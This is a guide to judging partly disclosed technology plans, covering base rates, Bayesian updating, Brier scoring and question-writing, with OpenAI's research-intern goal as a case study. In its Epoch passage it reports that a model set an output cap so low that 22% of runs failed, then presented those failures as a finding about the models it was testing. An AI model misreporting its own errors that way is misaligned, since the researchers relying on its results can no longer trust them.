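# How to judge a company's claims about a technology plan it has only partly disclosed

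## The forecasting problem and the terms it needs

Companies often announce new technology products months or years before anyone can buy them. The announcement usually gives a date and a performance figure, and perhaps a photograph or a test result. The company withholds other facts, sometimes to protect a trade secret and sometimes because they are unflattering, and an outsider generally cannot tell which. Partial disclosure means publishing some facts about a plan or product while withholding others that the company has or could obtain. Investors, customers, suppliers and competitors have to decide what to do before the missing facts come out, so they need a forecast, which is a probability that the company will deliver what it promised.

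The tools for making a forecast come mostly from outside the technology business. Probability theory provides a rule for weighing evidence, psychologists have studied how people misjudge their own projects, and meteorologists worked out how to grade forecasts stated as percentages.

### An invented company

Larkfield Cooling is a fictional company in a common situation. Its founders say they have built a home air conditioner with no compressor or refrigerant gas, which cools by repeatedly squeezing and releasing a metal alloy. They promise it will use half the electricity of a good conventional unit, cost the same, and go on sale by 31 December 2028. Larkfield has published a photograph of a prototype, a graph from one 40-hour test, and the launch price. It has not published the alloy's composition, the number of squeezes the alloy survives, or the name of a factory.

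The company needs to raise money next spring, and everyone who speaks for it owns shares in it. They are insiders, meaning founders, executives, employees or investors who know more than the public and gain if the public believes the plan. Two professors of materials science, neither of whom has handled the alloy, have said that it will crack before the end of its first summer.

### Five questions inside one claim

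People who argue about whether Larkfield's machine is "real" are usually arguing about several things at once. Viability means whether a technology works, meets its stated specification, and can be made at a cost and scale that someone will pay for. Add the laws of physics and the calendar, and there are five questions:

- Is it physically possible? Thermodynamics limits how efficient any cooling machine can be, and a figure beyond that limit would end the discussion.
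- Does it work now? The prototype in the photograph either cools a room today or it doesn't.
- Will it meet the specification? That means half the electricity, in production units, in hot weather, for as long as people expect an air conditioner to last.
- Will it arrive on time? Customers must be able to buy one by 31 December 2028.
- Will it pay? Larkfield must make the units in quantity for less than customers will give for them.

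These questions can have different answers. Larkfield might have a prototype that cools a room well but costs as much as a car. It might miss its date by three years and then sell millions. The professors' objection is about durability, so it bears on the specification, and they could be entirely right even if the prototype works in the laboratory.

Public agencies that oversee technology projects also separate these matters. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a scale of technical maturity from 1 to 9. Level 1 means paper studies of a concept, laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4, and level 9 means successful operation in the intended setting. The guide warns that a readiness assessment does not measure a project's ability to meet its cost, schedule or performance goals. The Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness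 Levels* cover some of what the scale leaves out by rating a technology on 17 further risks, including the price customers will accept, the supply of inputs and the attitude of regulators.

The full promise needs several things to go right together, which makes it less likely than any one of them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that the machine is physically possible, an 80% chance that Larkfield has a working prototype if it is possible, a 50% chance that production units meet the specification if the prototype works, and a 40% chance that those units reach customers by the promised date if they meet it. The chance of all four is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.152, or about 15%, although none of the four numbers looks especially low. This estimate does not consider profit. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) makes the same point with a building site, where late materials,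 a strike and freak weather may each be improbable, but the chance of at least one can be substantial, and people do not judge this well by intuition.

### Why "believe them or not" is the wrong form of answer

An observer of Larkfield is forecasting an event, such as a Larkfield air conditioner being on sale at the promised price by 31 December 2028. The founders' sincerity matters only as far as it changes the chance of that event. A founder can describe the plan sincerely and be wrong about the alloy, or exaggerate heavily and still ship on time because the engineers were good. Most people, if asked about Larkfield, will say whether they believe the founders, which mixes up honesty with success.

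A yes-or-no forecast also leaves out the probability, which decisions depend on. A landlord whose air conditioner is failing might want 80% confidence before waiting for Larkfield's. A compressor manufacturer might start a defensive research programme at 10%, because a surprise could ruin the company. If both accept a forecast of 25%, the landlord can sensibly decide not to wait while the manufacturer starts its research. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide to grading forecasts from the World Meteorological Organization, distinguishes a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happened, from its value, meaning how much it helps somebody decide. The forecaster's job is to get the quality right and let the people using the forecast weigh their own costs.

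### Starting from similar cases

Kahneman and Tversky divide a forecaster's information into case data and base-rate data. Case data are what the forecaster knows about Larkfield itself, such as the alloy, the founders and the 40-hour graph. Base-rate data describe how similar ventures turned out. People rely heavily on case data even when they are scarce and unreliable, and Kahneman and Tversky call the neglect of base rates "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction".

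A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to guide a forecast. The base rate is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. Choosing the class takes judgement, because a broader class gives a steadier base rate but includes less similar cases, and there is no formula for how much similarity to give up. "New household appliances that a young company promised by a date" would give plenty of cases, but most of them would involve nothing as novel as Larkfield's alloy. "Air conditioners without compressors" would be a much closer match but might contain three examples.

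Novel products are the hardest to match with past cases, since each looks like nothing before it. For such products, Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing a different quantity. An air conditioner and a satellite are hard to compare by development cost in dollars but fairly easy to compare by the percentage each project went over budget, because over-optimistic planning is common to both.

If the forecaster chooses a class of 100 promises, of which 10 came true on time, the starting probability, or prior, for Larkfield is 10%. These numbers are made up, but real ones can be found in records of past technology forecasts.

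### Updating with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells the forecaster how far to move from that 10% when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 10% is 0.10/0.90, or odds of 1 to 9. The rule, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, comes to this:

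new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Larkfield publishes a test in which an outside laboratory confirms the efficiency figure. Suppose also that 60% of companies that go on to deliver can show such a test at this stage, as can 20% of those that go on to fail, since a good prototype does not guarantee a working factory. The likelihood ratio is then 0.60/0.20 = 3. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 1/(1 + 3) = 25%.

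Counting companies gives the same result. Of the 100 companies, 10 deliver, and 6 of those can show a test. The other 90 fail, and 18 of those can also show a test. So 24 companies can show a test, and 6 of them, a quarter, deliver.

A good independent test has made success two and a half times as probable as before, but it hasn't settled the question. Failure is still three times as probable as success because failures were so common to begin with.

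Evidence should change a forecast only if its probability depends on whether the claim is true. Founders give confident interviews whether or not their companies will deliver. If 95% of founders in each group would have given the interview, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay the same, however impressive the interview. A missing test can also be evidence. If the test would be missing for 40% of companies that will deliver and 80% of those that won't, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.80, or one half, and would lower a 10% forecast to about 5%.

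The rule also helps locate the source of a disagreement. If a sceptic starts at 2% and an enthusiast at 50%, and both agree that the laboratory test deserves a ratio of 3, the sceptic ends at about 6% and the enthusiast at 75%. They differ only because they started from different probabilities, so they would do better to argue about which past cases resemble Larkfield.

### Telling good forecasts from bad ones

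If Larkfield misses its date, that one result cannot show whether 25% was a good forecast. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and results, and it can only be judged over many forecasts. Events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, point out that one false statement does not discredit the person who gave it 70%, but someone who gave 70% to 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 proved true, clearly has a problem. A forecaster who says 80% is overconfident if those events happen 70% of the time and underconfident if they happen 95% of the time.

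Calibration alone is a low bar. A forecaster who gives every company the base rate of 10% will be well calibrated if the rate holds, and will never distinguish a Larkfield from a fraud. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here are four forecasts about four different companies' promises:

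| Promise | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10² = 0.01 |
| B | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70² = 0.49 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20² = 0.04 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10² = 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.55, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Promise B accounts for nearly all of that score.

Now take someone who answers only "I believe them" or "I don't", and who leans the same way on each promise. That person's forecasts are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the score is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. A person who knew nothing and said 50% every time would also score 0.25. Being right three times out of four, with total certainty, has earned no more than a shrug. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarks that a forecaster who puts down only "zeros and unities" without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". (Brier's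 own version adds up the gaps for the event and for its opposite, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.)

Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the lowest expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The choice of q doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. For example, a forecaster who believes 25% and announces it has an expected score of 0.1875. Rounding down to "no" raises that to 0.25, and rounding up to "yes" raises it to 0.75.

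A forecaster can get a low score without skill, and WMO cautions that this is easier the rarer the event. If 5% of ambitious promises come true, a forecaster who says 5% every time will score 0.0475 without being able to tell which promises will be kept. Comparing a forecaster's score with the score from always forecasting the base rate corrects for this. In the table, one promise in four came true, so a flat forecast of 25% would have scored 0.1875, and 0.14 is a modest improvement. Four forecasts are far too few to show that the improvement came from skill.

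### Why the obvious shortcuts fail

Larkfield's founder certainly knows the most about the plan, but trusting the founder's public statement is a poor shortcut. A founder raising money in the spring would probably say much the same thing if the alloy were cracking. The founder's knowledge is also less complete than it looks. Kahneman and Tversky observe that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, can hide the relevance of base rates. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) call this the inside view, in which even honest planners treat their project as unique, base the forecast on their own plan, and end up too optimistic.

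Deferring to the most eminent critic has a different weakness. A professor of materials science knows a great deal about how alloys crack, but not which alloy Larkfield uses, because Larkfield has not said. The professor also has no special knowledge of factory schedules or what people pay for air conditioners. People can easily treat a strong objection on one of the five questions as a verdict on all of them. Kahneman and Tversky also report finding the same ordinary errors of judgement in experts and laypeople.

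Another option is to compromise by taking the midpoint of the founder's 90% and the professor's 2%, which is 46%. No argument supports that number, even if it feels fair, and it ignores the base rate. The founder can also easily manipulate it, raising it to 50% just by saying 98%.

Averaging goes wrong even when both parties are honest and careful. Suppose two independent inspectors each start from the 10% base rate. One examines the alloy and the other the production line. Each finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and reports 25%, so the average is also 25%. Yet if the two findings are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, or 50%. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) object that an average can never lie outside the range of the opinions averaged, even where separate pieces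 of evidence ought to add up. They propose multiplying the odds instead. Their simplest formula would give 10% here because it counts the low base rate twice, but they adjust it for people who share background knowledge.

If both inspectors had read the same laboratory report, there would be only one ratio of 3 to count, and 25% would be correct. The forecaster therefore has to find out what each inspector looked at before combining their two estimates of 25%. Weatherson (2024), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, likewise concludes that how to combine two experts' opinions depends on how they are related.

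## Rewriting the claim as questions that can be settled

A starting probability of 10% for Larkfield means little until the forecaster specifies the event it refers to. "Larkfield will change home cooling by 2028" is too vague, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether it came true. Resolution criteria are the written conditions, date and judge that decide whether a forecast event happened. For Larkfield, the criteria might be that, by 31 December 2028, a consumer magazine with no ties to the company orders one air conditioner at the announced price and receives it within 30 days.

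Getting from an announcement to criteria like these takes five steps:

1. Copy the company's exact words, with the speaker and the date.
2. Separate the words that commit the company to something from the words that express a hope.
3. List what is public, what the statement implies, and what is unknown.
4. Write one question for each of the five levels of viability, with a threshold, a date and a judge.
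5. Add a question for the case where the company changes its plan.

In 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set two goals with target dates. One of those dates has passed, so the claim is good to practise on.

### What OpenAI said in October 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025. He said, "We think it is plausible that by September of next year ...", with "a legitimate AI researcher" to follow by March 2028. The quotations come from Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reprinted by Ammon News (2026).

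Read literally, this committed OpenAI to nothing, because a statement in October that an event is plausible can be true even if the event hasn't happened by the following September. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that OpenAI was "tracking toward" both goals, which turned a hope into a prediction, and the headline went further with "will have". Bellan also reported that OpenAI completed a restructuring on the same day, which gave it new ways to raise capital.

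"On track" is no firmer than "plausible", since a project can be on track today and late next month. "Production-ready" is also weak, because a company can use the phrase before it has made any units for sale. A commitment states what the company will do, how much of it and by what date, in terms an outsider can check. The best commitments also penalize the company if it fails, for example by requiring refunds to customers who ordered early. A forecaster can still put a probability on an event the company only hopes for, but if the event doesn't happen, the company hasn't broken a promise.

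The public part of the plan was little more than two job titles and two dates. The titles implied that an intern would do useful work on problems chosen by someone else, while a researcher would choose some of the problems. In his sentence, Altman did not specify how long the tasks would be, how often the assistant had to succeed at them, how much help it could have, or who would decide that it had qualified.

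People supplied the missing details themselves. In March 2026, S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described the planned intern as capable of "independently tackling specific research problems end-to-end". *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) said it would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. Both accounts are second-hand and don't bind OpenAI, but they show what an attentive reader could reasonably have expected six months before the deadline.

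### What OpenAI announced in September 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that day that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regarded the model as the automated research intern. Three days later, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI formally announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

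That definition appeared in the post that declared success, more than ten months after Altman set the goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Anyone who had written down the March descriptions would also notice that "independently" had changed to "under human direction".

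OpenAI did publish figures, mostly about how much its staff use AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although the company noted that its supply of computing had also grown a lot.

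None of these figures measures whether the system can do what the definition requires. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. The eWeek article *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers those agents could replace.

The figures on success are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the last six months, however, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is consistent with "under human direction", but four to eight hours is at most one working day, and the definition includes tasks of a few days. High-level planning also remained a minimal share of what the agents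 produced.

### Three ways to settle the same goal

A forecaster who used OpenAI's definition and let OpenAI judge whether it had been met would answer yes. The definition is easy to meet because it includes no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. A system that finished one in ten three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every hour, would arguably qualify.

An outside test can use a stricter standard. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave each of six models 11 realistic tasks in five areas, including research design, short research reports and graphic design. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task with no human help.

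The October results covered GPT-6 Astra, the model that Pachocki had called the intern. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the items on which Epoch would grade an employee. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

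By Epoch's standard, the answer is no. This does not contradict OpenAI, because Epoch allowed no human direction and included work that few research interns do, such as graphic design. Hong and colleagues write that the models' output can be helpful but a person still has to check it and fix the mistakes. Many supervisors would say the same of a human intern. A closer test of OpenAI's definition would let a supervisor answer questions and correct the model, and would record the hours of supervision each task took.

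A third possible criterion is the effect on research speed, which arguably matters most to anyone worried or hopeful about where this leads. OpenAI gave no figure for it. The company wrote that its findings fit a broad internal impression of "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warned that the overall pace would probably not keep up with its usage figures. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, argues that a large rise in code output need not bring an equal rise in research speed (some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling). For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project still takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 as long as before, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

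In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main statistical estimate as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

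METR's tentative guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7 times the old rate. "Anthropic is progressing twice as fast" would then be roughly true, but "AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress" would be false. The speed question has no published answer for OpenAI.

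The choice of criterion affects both the answer and the forecaster's score, so a forecaster could improve their score by choosing the criterion afterwards. Suppose someone had said in October 2025 that there was a 70% chance of an AI research intern by September 2026. The forecast's squared error is 0.09 under OpenAI's definition and 0.49 under Epoch's standard, and it can't be scored yet under a speed criterion.

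### Errors in writing the question

The most common error is to use a vague threshold. "Intern-level" is vague because some interns need constant supervision and others publish papers. Putting a number in the question does not always solve the problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. When an estimate is that close to the threshold, small choices of method determine the answer. It is better to name the method in advance and ask about several thresholds, such as 1.5, 2 and 3.

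Another error is to let the company be the only judge. OpenAI may well have graded itself honestly, and it published some unflattering figures, but it had an interest in the result, as futurists do when they grade their own predictions. An outsider who sees the same evidence may judge it differently. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

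Asking the company's staff instead does not solve the problem. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May 2026, it concluded that an internal survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. An outside judge needs access to the work, and even then may not be free to publish everything. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

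Some questions can be settled only if the company succeeds. "Will OpenAI build a true AI researcher?" has no deadline, so it can never resolve as no. "Will an independent evaluator find that OpenAI met its goal by March 2028?" has a deadline but may have the same fault, because OpenAI might never admit an evaluator. The criteria have to say how the question resolves if nobody reports a result. The simplest rule is that it resolves as no if nobody has shown the result by the deadline. The forecast then covers both whether OpenAI achieves the goal and whether anyone shows that it did. Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI a 30% chance of having the system on time, a 50% chance of allowing an outside trial if it does, and an 80% chance of passing that trial. The forecast for "passes an outside trial" should be 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 12%, compared with 30% for having the system on time.

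### Criteria for the March 2028 goal

OpenAI's September post describes the 2028 goal as an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Supervision could mean anything from approving a budget to rewriting every plan, so usable criteria have to specify how much is allowed. Using a scheme from Epoch AI, the post also divides AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the results. A researcher should be able to do all six within a broad topic, while an intern can leave the deciding and most of the designing to someone else.

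In a suitable trial, outside researchers might write 20 research briefs and keep them private until the trial begins. Each brief gives a topic and a computing budget but no method, and would take an experienced researcher about a month, much longer than the intern's few days. The system makes one attempt at each brief, and people may stop it for safety but may not steer it. Experienced researchers work on the same briefs, and three reviewers compare the reports without knowing which came from the system. The system passes if the reviewers judge at least 10 of its 20 reports to be as good as the human ones.

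Twenty briefs would be expensive, but the result of a smaller trial would depend too much on luck. A system that could match the humans on only 30% of such briefs would have a 15% chance of matching them on at least five out of ten, and about a 5% chance of matching them on at least ten out of twenty.

With that trial as the specification, each level of viability gets its own question:

| Level | What must happen | Deadline | Judge |
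|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | Any developer's system completes one month-long brief without steering, and another team reproduces the main result | 31 December 2030 | The team that reproduces it |
| Works now | An OpenAI system completes one such brief, and OpenAI releases the full record of the work | 31 March 2027 | Two outside researchers, named in advance |
| Meets the specification | An OpenAI system passes the 20-brief trial | 31 December 2030 | The three reviewers |
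| Arrives on time | A system that OpenAI had by 31 March 2028 passes the trial | Results by 30 September 2028 | The three reviewers |
| Pays | A system that passes costs less per acceptable report than the human researchers did, counting computing at list prices and all human checking | 31 December 2030 | An outside accountant |
| Plan changes | OpenAI moves the date, drops the goal or publishes a new definition of it | 31 March 2028 | A named person who compares saved copies of OpenAI's statements |

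"By March 2028" could mean the first day of the month or the last, and the table uses the last, which favors OpenAI. It also allows six months for the trial, so that a successful system isn't counted as a failure because the reviewers were slow. Any system that arrives on time also meets the specification by 2030, so a forecaster who gives arriving on time a higher probability than meeting the specification by 2030 has made a mistake.

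The system could easily cost either more or less than human researchers. At 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000 and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million, so a system that used as much computing as OpenAI's heaviest users might do excellent research and still cost more than the researchers.

Someone who cares mainly about research speed can also ask, in METR's terms, whether an outside assessor with access to OpenAI's data will estimate by 30 September 2028 that AI has made OpenAI's models improve at least twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The same question can be repeated for three times and five times as fast. It needs a fallback, because the benchmarks behind such estimates may not remain useful until 2028. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for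 AI research are getting harder to measure. The criteria could name a replacement benchmark now, or a person who will choose one without knowing how OpenAI's models score on it.

Asking separately whether the plan has changed keeps a new plan from altering the other questions. Suppose OpenAI announces in January 2028 that it is now aiming for an "AI research partner" in 2029. The plan-change question resolves as yes that day, and the others stay open on their original terms, whatever OpenAI calls the system by then.

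## Setting a starting probability from past technology forecasts

The 10% starting probability for Larkfield's air conditioner came from an invented class of 100 promises. Most real records cover forecasts by futurists, engineers and government planners, and few track the promises of individual companies. Success rates in the main studies range from 14% to 76%. Before using one of these figures, a forecaster needs to find out what counted as a success and which forecasts were left out.

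### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts grade the list. Each expert independently rated every forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) through 3 ("not yet") to 5 (a prediction that looked absurd). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. Satellite broadcasts direct to homes scored very well, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining scored near the bottom.

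About 45% of the forecasts passed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, compares that with how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They would also have backed some of the "less likely" innovations on a second list at odds of five to one, or 83%, so they presumably gave the first 100 higher probabilities. If they gave each of the 100 a probability of 92.5%, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925², or about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%. Muehlhauser also considers milder readings of what they wrote and still finds them overconfident.

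The 45% average also combines fields with very different accuracy. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, and no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They took 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade those within their expertise, with partial credit for near misses. The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti quote Albright's explanation that computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 and its cost was falling, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

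The Army study scored forecasts generously. A forecast earned full marks if anyone in any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into even experimental use. Price didn't matter. Kott and Perconti also removed the original caveats, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into a flat statement that the technology would be available. The 0.76 figure is therefore no guide to whether a particular company will sell a particular product at a stated price.

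Larkfield's machine is more like the weapons and vehicles than the electronics, so the lower figures are more relevant to it. The OpenAI goals belong in the computing group, but that should not raise OpenAI's starting probability by much. Cheaper computing makes it more likely that somebody will build an automated researcher, but that may not be OpenAI, because its competitors buy computing too.

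### The same rule, two different success rates

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) judged dates more strictly in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counting a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report the study's success rates as 38 to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

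Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, the oldest from 1964, and managed to check 435 of them. The success rate for technology forecasts was 37%. Looking further ahead made no clear difference. Across all subjects, the success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

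Long-range technology forecasts succeeded 14% of the time in one study and 37% in the other, under the same rule. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of documents, since Open Philanthropy had selected the later set partly for analytical rigour. A company's launch announcement may not closely resemble either set.

Another problem is that Mullins could not establish the outcomes of 326 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. Among the other 435, there were 152 successes, or 35%. If all 326 unchecked forecasts failed, the true success rate was 20% (152/761), and if they all succeeded, it was 63%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the width of the range shows that the 35% figure is quite uncertain.

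Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time and expert forecasts 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the gap is weak evidence against experts in general. Mullins's conclusion that every method beat a random guess has even less support. He estimated that guessing would succeed 21% of the time and tested whether each method did significantly worse. A method could pass that test without being better than guessing, and the experts' success rate was 17% after Mullins removed some outliers.

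### Whether it will happen and when

A failed forecast can mean that the technology never arrived or that it arrived in the wrong year. Mullins's figures can be used to roughly separate the two. Excluding outliers, the events predicted in 236 of 423 forecasts (56%) had happened at some point, and 152 of those 236 (64%) had happened within the permitted window. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall success rate of 36%. Nearly a third of the failed forecasts were wrong only about timing.

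The window is too strict for a question with a deadline, because it counts an event that came much earlier than forecast as a failure. Larkfield would satisfy "on sale by 31 December 2028" if it launched tomorrow. Mullins found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. If half of the 84 badly timed events came early, then 194 of the 423, or 46%, had happened by the end of the window.

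That finding about early and late errors leaves out the 187 events that had not happened when Mullins checked, because timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened. Some of the 187 may still happen, decades late, so the finding should not reassure anyone about delays. Companies' launch dates have their own track record and need a separate correction.

Fye and colleagues concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and numerical methods were best at predicting when. Mullins's later data do not support the conclusion about experts. In that sample, 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) had come true, on time or not, compared with 52 of 78 trend forecasts (67%). But almost all the expert forecasts came from one document, so this is weak evidence against experts in general.

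In the post *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser reports his impression that past futurists judged feasibility fairly well, were often too optimistic about dates, and had little idea which feasible products would make commercial sense. This is one reader's summary of a lot of history, without a count to support it. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) gives some support to the claim about commercial sense. It followed up the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and found that few had large markets by 2017 and only four had sales above $10 billion.

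For Larkfield, the five questions about viability therefore need different starting probabilities. A record of which technologies eventually worked can help estimate whether the machine is possible, but it would give far too high a probability that the machine will be profitable.

### What a success rate leaves out

In a later survey for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for lessons in the whole record of long-range forecasting and found it difficult to learn much of value. One reason is vague wording. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can judge whether it was right without first deciding how accurate a reliable forecast is. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources Mullins's team found counted only those aged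 15 and over, and their figures differed substantially.

Most forecasters also didn't state how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Kahn and Wiener are among the few who left enough clues to try.

A forecaster's track record also depends on how difficult the forecasts were. Anyone can build a good record by predicting near-certainties, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. This shows good judgement about bets but would not help much in spotting the rare company that delivers. A fair comparison needs a baseline, such as a forecast that simply extends the existing trend, and the old studies rarely have one. Mullins's 21% was an attempt at a baseline, but Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, did not find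 it convincing.

Muehlhauser adds that many forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers, and that they may have worked quite differently from forecasters today. Unlike a RAND panel predicting the weather service, the founders of a company like Larkfield can also work long hours to make their forecast come true, and they can lose their investors if they publish a cautious one.

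The records are still useful, because a pattern found in several studies deserves more trust than any single percentage. Studies by Albright, by Kott and Perconti, and by Fye and colleagues all found that forecasts about computers or information technology did better than the rest, even though the studies used different forecasts and scored them differently.

### Who marks the predictions

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of computing, has claimed 86% accuracy for 147 of his predictions. Kurzweil's side counted 115 as correct and another 12 as near enough because they were off by a year or two. A programmer later marked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions by their exact wording and accepted 4 out of 59, or 7%. The gap is too large to be explained by ordinary differences between the two samples. The same programmer marked several other well-known futurists, and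 the best of those who had been specific enough to score reached 10%.

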